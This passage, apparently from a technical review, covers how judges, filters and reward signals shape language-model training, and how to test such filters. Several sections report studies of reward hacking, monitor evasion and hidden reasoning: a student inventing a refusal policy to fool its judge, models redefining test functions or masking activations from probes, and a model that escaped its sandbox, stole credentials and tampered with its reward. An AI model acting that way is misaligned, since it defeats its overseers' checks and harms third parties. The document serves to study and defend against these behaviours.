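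The language experiment extended Feng and colleagues' work on news summaries from one round to 15. It used a smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, and the filter that selects summaries by their word overlap with human-written ones. The student's score rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while without filtering it fluctuated around its starting point. We can infer little about biased judges from the lack of a decline, because this filter used human-written summaries.

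### How repeated choices remove variety

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse repeated selection when the student reproduces its training distribution perfectly. In their model, a person sees K outputs and picks output x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r is the reward. The next model trains on the picks. In every round, the average of exp(r) rises by at least

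((K − 1)/K) × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. Improvement depends on variety, since the guaranteed gain is large only while outputs differ in reward. Selection also uses that variety up. In the limit, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the first model did.

When K is very large, t rounds turn the first distribution p₀ into

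pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x))

The table of exploits uses this rule, with exp(r) in place of the acceptance rate. The exploits in the table have the highest reward, so only they would remain.

Ferbach and colleagues ran ten rounds of judging and retraining with small images in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. Although this reward did not target a particular class, the proportions of the ten classes still grew steadily more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Guo and colleagues saw a growing tilt towards easy questions during self-training, which may have a similar cause.

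### Language models over several rounds

Experiments so far differ in how language models change over repeated rounds. The worst results come from *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), which ran five rounds with four models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote programs and trained on 5,000 of them. In one condition, a filter kept programs that compiled. In another, the model judged its own programs and kept the quarter for which it most favoured the word "good" over "bad". The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

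| Model | Before the first round | No filter | Programs that compile | Model judges itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 8.5 / 7.4 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |

The fourth model, Code Llama-7B, also ended below its starting scores under every filter. None of the models improved first and declined later. With the compile filter, Qwen's HumanEval+ score fell from 37.2% to 12.2% in the first round. Such a sudden drop suggests that the retraining itself damaged the model. Checking that programs compile could do little to prevent this, since a program can compile and still be wrong.

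Song and colleagues also prove that if a model gives everything it is likely to write the same chance of acceptance, κ, then filtering its own output leaves its distribution unchanged, because p × κ/κ = p. They worry that a model's judgement drifts along with its writing until it approves everything. One measurement fits this. In the fifth round, 32% of the programs that Qwen chose from its own work passed a basic execution check, about the same as the 33% without a filter, compared with 90% of those selected by the compile filter. But self-judging also gave three of the four models their best final HumanEval+ score. These are mostly single runs, and Qwen's lead over the compile filter is four problems out of 164.

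Repeated retraining without a judge doesn't reliably strengthen a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or misanthropy, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on each generation's output for up to 20 cycles. The traits mostly stayed level or faded. When the training data were free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification, which they defined as a rise of at least 15 points out of 100. The arithmetic of selection predicts this, since without a filter every kind of output has the same acceptance rate.

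Traits did grow when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to favour the latest model's answers over the original model's, and kept training the same weights from cycle to cycle. In some runs, the trait rose to an extreme. Restarting from the original model in each cycle mostly prevented this.

Other systems improved for a few rounds and then slowed. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of images and text on its own filtered output for four rounds. The judge gained 10% on average in the first round and about 3% in each later one. The share of data that passed its filter rose from 19% to 43%, but the calendar example shows that this share can rise whether or not the data improves. *LegalDrill* (2026), a method for legal reasoning, also ran four rounds and made most of its gains in the first two, as judged by another language model. *RemoteZero*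 (2026), which locates things in satellite and aerial images, improved for six rounds and was levelling off by the last. It continued to improve when the researchers kept adding questions to the pool.

None of these three reported a decline, but a decline could be hard to see after so few rounds. In the calendar example, the share of good work falls by only 2.5 points between the third and sixth rounds. Longer reinforcement learning runs have shown a clearer peak. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work on code in which accuracy rose and then collapsed, and stopping early recovered part of the lost accuracy.

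When a model labels its own training data, the labels can become more or less accurate over repeated rounds. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to 35.06% by the fifth round, which the paper attributes to the model setting itself harder questions. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), where training uses a small share of human-labelled data, label accuracy rose over three rounds.

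### Fresh data, a fixed teacher or a new judge

Enough fresh human data can stop an exploit from compounding. Suppose that in the calendar example, a fixed share h of each training set is sound human repairs, and ordinary failures have already disappeared. In each round, the judge's preference multiplies a small share of exploits by 1.11, and the human data multiplies it by 1 − h. If h is above 10%, the exploits eventually disappear. If h is 5%, they level off at half of the training data.

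Ferbach and colleagues prove a related guarantee. If people choose among K outputs and the chosen ones make up less than 1/K of the training data, the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the real data, however many times it is retrained. With K = 4 and chosen outputs making up a sixth of the data, the limit is 0.92 nats. In their image experiment, training on a mixture that was two-thirds real images kept the classes roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

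Small amounts of fresh, verified data may not help. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, models kept 25% of their initial score after five rounds of filtering by execution, but only 18% when 5% of the data was fresh and verified. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) likewise found that a limited amount of real data didn't protect an image generator when someone deliberately made bad selections.

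Using a fixed teacher breaks the loop more directly. If every student in the calendar example trained on attempts by the original teacher, exploits would make up 5.6% of the data in every round. The drawback is that the attempts never get better than what that teacher can produce. Restarting the student from its original weights is a weaker measure because, although it limits the damage that builds up in the weights, a habit can still return through the data if the latest student generates it.

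An updated judge can undo some of the harm. If, after three rounds, the developers taught the calendar judge to reject 90% of exploits, the next round would cut the exploits' share from 8.4% to 1.0%. In Yi and colleagues' model, an update changes θ_c, the point the student moves toward, so it helps only if the new point is closer to the truth. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) supports this with a simulation of repeated reinforcement learning in which the judge was updated to match a trusted scorer more closely. The gap between the judge's scores and true quality shrank with each update, though the gains began to level off after three rounds.

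New data from the student can also teach the judge to reward a bias at first. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers retrained the judge five times on comparisons between the student's answers. In the early rounds, a bias in those answers spread to nearly all of them. Both answers in most new comparisons then had the bias, so choosing between them no longer rewarded it, and the bias grew much more slowly in the fifth round. Answer quality also improved more slowly in that round.

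*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) uses a running average of the student's weights over many training steps as the judge, so the judge changes with the student. The paper argues that only lasting improvements carry over to this judge, which then accepts fewer wrong examples. Averaging should remove brief fluctuations, but an exploit that the judge accepts in every batch would also carry over. Human judges may change too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models people whose tastes shift as they use a system, and finds that preferences can drift and variety can collapse unless real data stabilizes the training loop.

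## Using the judge as a reward instead of a filter

If developers shorten each round of judging and retraining to one small update, the loop becomes reinforcement learning. The student makes a few attempts, the judge scores them, an update makes the high-scoring attempts slightly more likely, and the updated student tries again. Researchers call the score a reward and the student a policy.

### When a filter and a reward give the same update

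Reinforcement learning adjusts the student's parameters θ to raise its average reward. If the student produces trajectory z with probability p(z; θ) and earns r(z) for it, the gradient of the average reward (the direction that raises it fastest) is

∇ Σ p(z; θ) r(z) = Σ p(z; θ) r(z) ∇log p(z; θ)

because ∇p equals p × ∇log p. The right-hand side is an average over the student's own attempts. Developers can therefore estimate it by sampling N attempts, multiplying each attempt's ∇log p by its reward, and averaging the results. This is the policy-gradient method.

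Suppose the reward is 1 when the judge accepts an attempt and 0 when it rejects one, and that it accepts K of the N attempts. The rejected attempts drop out of the sum. The two methods then move the parameters in these directions, with both sums running over the accepted attempts:

policy gradient: (1/N) Σ ∇log p(z; θ)

supervised fine-tuning: (1/K) Σ ∇log p(z; θ)

The two steps point in the same direction, but the policy-gradient step is K/N times as long. In the calendar example, the judge accepted five of eight attempts, so the step is five-eighths as long. A higher learning rate would make up the difference.

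The match holds for a single training step on attempts by the current student. A second step on the same attempts uses data from an earlier version of the student, and a filter on another model's attempts never meets the condition that the current student produced them.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with others at the same task:

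advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With five accepted attempts out of eight, each accepted attempt gets a weight of +0.77 and each rejected one gets −1.29. Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected direction of the update for a task, since accepted attempts can only gain probability that other attempts lose. But it explicitly pushes down the probability of every rejected attempt, which is how a strict judge can teach a student to refuse questions it could answer. If the judge gives all eight attempts the same verdict, every weight is zero and the student learns nothing from that task.

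### What fresh attempts make possible

A filter works on a fixed pool, so it can multiply a behaviour's share of the data by at most 1/a, and it can't teach an exploit that the pool doesn't contain. Suppose a student finds an exploit once in 10,000 attempts. A pool of 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no example. A reinforcement learning run with 400 updates of 256 attempts each makes 102,400 attempts, so it would produce the exploit about ten times even if the student never changed. Rewarding each example also makes the student more likely to produce another.

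GRPO gives the most weight to rare successes. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9. If half succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. An exploit that produces the only success on a task the student can't solve honestly therefore gets nearly four times the weight of an ordinary success on a moderately difficult task.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the results of such a search in 2022, with the same small judges and large reference model as in its best-of-n tests. The large model's rating again rose and then fell while the small judge's score kept rising. The curve for reinforcement learning had a different form,

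R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The harmful term grows as d log d, compared with d² for best-of-n. At a given distance reinforcement learning may do less damage, but nothing like the logarithm of n limits how far it can go.

### Judges that reason before scoring

The obvious response is to use a better judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that write out their reasoning make safer rewards than judges that return a score directly. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores and used each one as the reward for three students of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold-standard judge then scored the students' answers to 1,000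 new prompts.

The direct-scoring judges all failed. Their students eventually earned close to the maximum reward from them, while the students' gold-standard scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold-standard score before it, but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

Student models trained with the reasoning judges kept improving on the gold-standard score. The judges' agreement with the gold standard before training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 100 is perfect agreement), didn't explain the difference.

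| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold standard | Students' gold-standard score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, direct score, with criteria written by the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

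The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to a collapse, while the 4-billion-parameter judge with the lowest agreement didn't. Agreement on a benchmark of ordinary answers is evidently a poor predictor of how reliable a judge will be when training rewards a student for finding its mistakes.

The high scores were also misleading. The Llama-3.1-8B student trained with the 4B reasoning judge was asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success. It refused, saying that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a comment praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned what the user had asked for. The gold-standard judge treated the policy as real and gave the answer a 9. Liu and colleagues inspected roughly 100 of the student's answers, and all of them used this strategy.

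The student's gold-standard score began to climb steeply only after 700 to 1,000 updates, by which time it had written at least 700,000 responses. An ordinary pool of candidates would be unlikely to contain the full strategy. Once the student had found the strategy, rewording the judge's instructions to warn against it didn't help.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. This 8-billion-parameter student scored 89.6% on the creative-writing half, just above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3, and 39.1% on the half with harder prompts. Another student, trained with a reasoning judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It inserted extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them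 as the user's.

Liu and colleagues found that a reasoning judge needed access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning to produce these results. A plausible explanation is that such a judge learns the gold standard's weaknesses along with its criteria, so a student that learns to exploit the judge also exploits the gold standard. If so, exploitation of the direct-scoring judges was easier to detect only because the gold standard didn't share their weaknesses. The gold standard in these experiments is also a model, so a rising gold score doesn't by itself show that a student has improved.

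### Rewards that overlook padding

An experiment with an exactly computable true reward avoids that problem. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, the researchers could compute exactly which features had determined each decision. The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation cites:

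F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

(It also subtracts points for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.)

One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to fix the decision. Suppose three features matter and the student cites those three plus five others. The verifier gives full marks, but precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the true score is 0.55.

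The student learned to do this. Its score from the flawed verifier reached 0.940 on new cases, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With the exact reward, two runs from the same starting point averaged 0.871. The explanations didn't use more words, so a length check would have missed the padding.

A verifier that checked only the final decision failed differently. The student almost always got the decision right, so all the attempts in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of 150 updates carried no training signal. The student's true score drifted to 0.714.

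Arunkumar and colleagues relate the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with exact training, to two measurable quantities:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of updates in which rewards within a group differ. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. On a second implementation these values fell to 0.57 and 0.18, so the formula can't reliably predict the size of the damage. The direction was more stable, as training on the sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven.

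This may seem to conflict with evidence that false rejects do more harm in reinforcement learning. But one such result, cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, comes from a study that inserted errors at random. A student can't learn to trigger random false accepts the way it can learn to pad its answers when padding earns a false accept every time.

Their one run with a language-model judge ended at 0.865, level with training on the exact reward. The judge only listed which features an explanation cited, and a program computed the reward from that list. Such a narrow task leaves the student little to exploit, but one run isn't enough to show that the arrangement is safe.

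### A jump from 5% to 95%

Reward hacking can also appear when researchers aren't looking for it. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs with four models and four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained on factual questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. After about 400 updates, the student's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a question set it never trained on, rose from about 5% to about 95%.

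Su then searched the answers to 150 SimpleQA questions for the correct answer or its main words.

| Model | Judged correct | Contains the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| After training on HotpotQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |

The post's summary gives 6.7% as the share of "correct" responses that contained the reference answer, but in the post's table 6.7% is the share of all responses. About 15% of the responses the judge accepted contained the reference answer. The table comes from the end of training, and the post doesn't explain why judged accuracy there is so far below the peak of 95%. Whichever figure is used, training did not add to the student's knowledge.

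The trained student had learned to write answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of invented "key context". To test whether layout alone could raise scores, Su had GPT-4o reformat the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The judge made these errors even though it was given the correct answers. Grading the trained student's answers five times gave nearly the same result each time, so averaging repeated verdicts would not have helped.

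Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and has seen no reward hacking since. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only one of the original 16 runs showed the problem, and the new judge now grades both training and evaluation.

### Dropping flagged answers or penalising them

Developers who expect some hacking can add a monitor, a second verifier that looks for it. They can then drop the flagged answers from the update, as a filter would, or give them a negative reward. Suppose the monitor misses a share m of all hacks. A missed hack earns A more than the average attempt, and a penalised one earns B less. The average push towards hacking is then

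dropping: mA

penalising: mA − (1 − m)B

Dropping can slow the growth of hacking but can't reverse it unless the monitor catches everything. If m is 10%, the push toward hacking is still positive, at a tenth of its strength without a monitor. At the same m, a penalty reverses the push once B exceeds A/9. But a penalty also increases the reward for evasion, because a hack that the monitor stops catching gains A + B, compared with A under dropping.

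*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found both effects. In its main task, the student, Qwen3-4B, is given programming problems, and a test function is run on its answer. The student can redefine that function so that any answer passes. As monitors, the researchers tried a language-model judge that reads the answer and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the student's internal activations. They ran each setting ten times.

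Most runs with ordinary penalties still ended in hacking. Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed it better, but they also led the student to shift its activations so that the probe no longer detected hacks. With the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the probe's score, the student ended up writing only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Dropping flagged answers stopped the student from learning to disguise its activations. In some runs, the student still hacked by exploiting mistakes the probe had made from the start. When the judge was the monitor, dropping flagged answers did not help.

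Dropping hacks isn't completely safe even with a perfect monitor. In experiments from 2025 with the same loophole, dropping every hack still let the hack rate rise gradually to 0.9%, while penalising every hack kept it near zero. Some answers solved the problem honestly but also redefined the test function. These didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in the training data and the model kept learning to redefine the function. In the same experiments, a probe trained on examples of this hack could also stop it, and Wong and colleagues confirmed this, but developers can't train such a probe for a hack they haven't seen.

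Simple tricks fooled the judges. A block of explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks by students trained without a monitor, and in 29% of hacks by students trained with a judge as monitor. The share that printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. The tricks also fooled three other models that had taken no part in training. Their accuracy as judges dropped by 30–34% on runs where the training judge's accuracy had dropped by 43%.

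As in Liu and colleagues' study, a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work during training. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes and were right 70% or 90% of the time suppressed hacking as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With a 90% accurate random monitor, a hack received an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the student couldn't increase the reward for hacks by changing how they looked. Four real monitors were also about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it.

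Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. The student hacked in every run when it could solve 20% of the problems at the start, and in 60% of runs when it could solve 49%. GRPO would produce this pattern because it gives large rewards for rare successes. When the student solves more problems honestly, success is less rare, so an exploit earns a smaller reward.

The researchers combined easier problems, more sensitive monitors and a stronger judge on two other tasks. On medical questions where the student could earn points by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, this combination reduced that behavior by 23 percentage points, to the level of a student trained without the loophole. On biographies where the student could earn points by inventing details, the improved judge reduced the rate of fabrication by 86 points, but a probe reduced it by only 9.

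### Penalties on written reasoning

A penalty can teach a student to stop mentioning a shortcut while still using it. Wong and colleagues cite *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025), which found that penalising reward hacking in a model's written reasoning can lead the model to obscure its reasoning and continue hacking.

Developers can also apply this kind of pressure by accident. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. It argues that this makes the model's reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. Models may be limited in how much they can hide. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's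 safety report for the model of that name, says that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does.

A filter can produce a milder version of the same problem. It can favor existing attempts that hide a shortcut, but a fixed filter can't push the student to invent new ways of hiding one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts take a shortcut, and half of those mention it in their reasoning. A judge that drops every attempt that mentions a shortcut leaves 900 attempts, 100 of which take one without mentioning it. The share of attempts with a shortcut falls from 20% to 11%, but the student no longer sees any example that admits to taking one.

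### Is a fixed pool safer?

These experiments support part of the case for offline filtering, in which the judge finishes its work before training starts. The student can't adapt to the judge, and developers can read the accepted data before training on it. The elaborate fake refusals in Liu and colleagues' study took hundreds of updates to emerge, and a student can't develop them from a single pass over a fixed pool.

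Filtering's advantage shrinks as selection gets stronger. Best-of-n with a very large n also selects for the judge's mistakes, and repeated rounds of filtering become more like reinforcement learning. A fixed pool also doesn't protect against exploits it already contains. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that trained on examples of mild reward hacking and then hacked in tasks where hacking required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The few cheating examples in Khalifa and colleagues' filtered set likewise prepared a student to cheat during later reinforcement learning.

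Fixed data may also shape a model's character more than its early place in the pipeline suggests. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that most of the safety-relevant properties it examined in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and warns against applying the result to other model families. If the result does hold for other models, a mistake in the filtered data could matter more than an equally common mistake in the reward.

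In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) found that fixed data caused over-optimisation and fresh data prevented it, which seems to reverse the comparison. They used three models: an oracle that represented the truth, a teacher trained on the oracle's answers, and a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. They define teacher hacking as the student getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle.

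This happened as training went on with a fixed set of the teacher's answers, but not when the teacher or the student wrote new answers during training. Tiapkin and colleagues identify the diversity of the data as the main reason, and recommend more varied prompts or a larger fixed set when generating new answers takes too much compute.

The results don't conflict, because imitation and reward have different targets. A student that imitates perfectly copies the teacher's mistakes but ends up no worse than the teacher. Fresh answers show it more of the teacher's distribution, so it is less likely to fit chance features of a small set. A student that maximises a reward without restraint ends up producing only the highest-scoring answers, no matter how little they resemble what the judge was trained on. Each fresh answer gives that student another chance to find a mistake in the judge.

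Filtered fine-tuning lies between the two. If the teacher and the judge stay fixed, the target is the teacher's distribution restricted to accepted answers, and new samples bring the student closer to that target without changing it. Sampling more from a fixed teacher should therefore be safer than repeating a small pool many times. Once the student becomes the teacher, the target changes every round, and fresh samples carry the same risk as in reinforcement learning.

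### A model trained in flawed environments

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) studies what happens when a large model gets many chances to exploit its rewards. Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run by a developer who hadn't put much work into preventing and detecting reward hacking.

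The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned far more than the exploits in those 80 environments. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials, and attacked its own infrastructure and that of other companies to get an answer key. One simulation recreated an incident in which an OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. In another, Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared to be real and then attacked it.

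It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in these tests. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents.

The model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader or when misconduct could not earn a high score. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. By contrast, a 2025 Anthropic study found that models which learned to reward hack on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated settings, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

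This limit makes the damage harder to find. The researchers report that ordinary behavioural tests barely revealed that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. If developers used such a model as a teacher, its answers to everyday requests might pass any filter. But its trajectories on graded tasks, which supply much of the data for training agents, could be full of exploits aimed at the grader.

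## Testing a filter before and after training on its choices

Developers can test a filter directly, using the first three tests in the table before training and the other three after it. They can't rely on the student's everyday behaviour to reveal a bad filter, because a student's faults can stay hidden, as Hacker-Opus's did.

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Label random samples of accepted and rejected trajectories by hand | The overall rates of false accepts and false rejects | Rare exploits, and faults that people overlook |
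| Count the judge's errors for each kind of task | Kinds of task on which the judge rejects or accepts nearly everything | Kinds nobody thought to separate |
| Plant known exploits and impossible tasks | Cheating that is too rare for a random sample | Exploits that resemble none of the planted ones |
| Train a second student on a random selection | A filter that adds nothing | Teacher traits that no verdict reveals, since both students inherit them |
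| Grade both students with a verifier that took no part in selection | Scores that rose only because the student learned the judge's taste | Errors that both verifiers share |
| Compare the students category by category | Losses that an average hides | Losses in categories with few test cases |

### Labelling the rejected pile too

Developers who label only accepted trajectories learn how much of the training set is bad, but not how many good trajectories the filter rejected. Labelling some accepted and some rejected trajectories and combining the labels gives the wrong error rates if the two groups' proportions in the sample differ from those in the full set. Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

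*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a cancer scan for 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of all patients with the same scan result, about 50 of the patients with normal scans have cancer, and the scan catches only 57% of all cancers.

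The remedy is to weight each pile by its size. If the filter keeps a fraction a of the pool, and the good share is g₁ among labelled accepted trajectories and g₀ among labelled rejected ones, then

φ = a g₁ / (a g₁ + (1 − a) g₀)

ψ = a(1 − g₁) / (a(1 − g₁) + (1 − a)(1 − g₀))

In the example of 1,000 calendar attempts, the judge kept 358. Suppose developers label 200 accepted attempts and find 151 good ones, then label 200 rejected attempts and find 9 good ones. Pooling the labels gives φ = 94% and ψ = 20%. The weighted formulas give 90% and 12.5%, which are close to the true values. The estimate of φ is still rough because it depends on only nine false rejects, and φ could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. Developers can use the two rates to calculate the breakdown point before training.

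Reading trajectories in full can also show that the whole labelling scheme is wrong. While building *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of agents hijacked by planted instructions, researchers found by inspection that an early protocol correctly labelled fewer than one in ten attacked trajectories. They rewrote the protocol, then read 200 trajectories from each of six categories as a final check, and found that some of an automatic reviewer's objections were mistaken.

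### How many labels are enough

If a judge wrongly accepts a share ψ of bad trajectories, the chance of finding no false accepts among n bad ones is (1 − ψ)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when ψ is about 3/n, so developers who find none can be 95% confident that ψ is below about 3/n.

| Bad trajectories labelled | Upper limit on ψ with no false accepts | Upper limit with three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 24% |
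| 100 | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The first column counts only bad trajectories. In a pool that is 30% bad, finding 300 of them takes about 1,000 labels.

The same arithmetic applies to the training set. About 1.2% of the examples in Khalifa and colleagues' filtered set contained cheating, so a random sample of 100 would have included no such examples 30% of the time, and a random sample of 300 would have included none in less than 3% of cases.

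A rare kind of task or failure needs its own sample. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, the judge found forbidden access to protected files in 129 of 4,413 trajectories, so a random sample of 100 would contain about three of these cases. The 91% agreement between two judges on such a sample is almost no evidence of whether either one reliably recognises this violation.

Yue and Vance recommend a check that needs few human labels. Before training the student, developers collect the answers it gives almost every time, which are usually right, and count how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. In their experiments, the student lost no more than 12% of the capitals it knew when the judge rejected at most two of the twelve correct answers about former states, and 28–98% when the judge rejected seven or more. The check fails if the student is overconfident. On one set of questions,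 Qwen's answers were right only half the time even when 29 of 32 samples agreed.

### Planting exploits and impossible tasks

Developers can write exploits themselves and see which ones the judge accepts. But a weakness in the judge matters only if the model happens to produce the text that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two rates:

exposure = how often the model produces a pattern × how often the judge accepts it

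The researchers tested 14 patterns in reinforcement learning, such as answering a mathematics problem with a single opening brace or only the words "Thought process:". The 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never produced these patterns by itself, so the researchers first taught it to produce each one at a chosen rate. At least one pattern then took hold in 12 of 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in only six.

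For a filter, dividing this product by the share of the pool kept gives the pattern's share of the training data. A low rate doesn't guarantee safety if reinforcement learning follows. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that a model that hacked less at the start could still reach widespread hacking sooner, because task order, learning rate and the number of attempts also mattered.

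A list of known patterns can't cover unknown ones. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading pattern with a fixed rule in two runs, exploitation began with a different pattern 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a way to catch cheating without knowing the exploit in advance. A set of 47 contract-review tests accidentally included one whose official answer was to flag a single full stop as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would give that answer, yet some agents scored 47 out of 47 because they had found saved answer keys among their files. With those files removed, the same setup scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants impossible cases on purpose and treats a perfect score as a sign of cheating. Developers could likewise include attempts at impossible tasks in a pool of candidate trajectories. Any solution the filter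 accepted for one of those tasks would be a false accept, which developers could identify without human labels.

### Training a second student on a random selection

A filter can select the examples it was designed to select and still not help the student. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored reasoning examples for structure and kept the top 15,607. Their average structure score was 0.836, compared with 0.587 for a random selection of the same size, but students trained on the two sets scored 69.5 and 69.0, respectively. Before the test, the researchers had predicted a gap of more than two points. Earlier results had seemed to show that smaller, more selective sets worked better, but those sets came from different versions of the data. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) also compared random selection with five ways of choosing examples by difficulty, and random selection was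 often the best.

The control should match the filtered set in size and mix of tasks, so that only the judge's choice among attempts at similar tasks can explain a difference. A second control drawn from the whole pool would also show how much the filter's bias towards easy tasks hurts the student.

Some researchers compare accepted data with rejected data instead, which makes the filter look more useful than it is. A random selection already contains a fraction a of accepted examples. If the student's results improve in proportion to the accepted share, then

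gain over random data = (1 − a) × gain over rejected data

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) used rejected examples as the control for its filter of software tasks, matching them within each of three collections. In one collection, the judge accepted 59.3% of the examples, so the filter's gain over random data would be only about 41% of its gain over rejected data. Too few rejected examples remained in that collection to fill the control, so the researchers took 31.5% of the control from accepted examples, which made the measured gap smaller than the true gap between accepted and rejected data. Zou and colleagues' filter kept 93% of its pool, so its gain over random data would be only 7% of its gain over rejected data, probably too small to measure.

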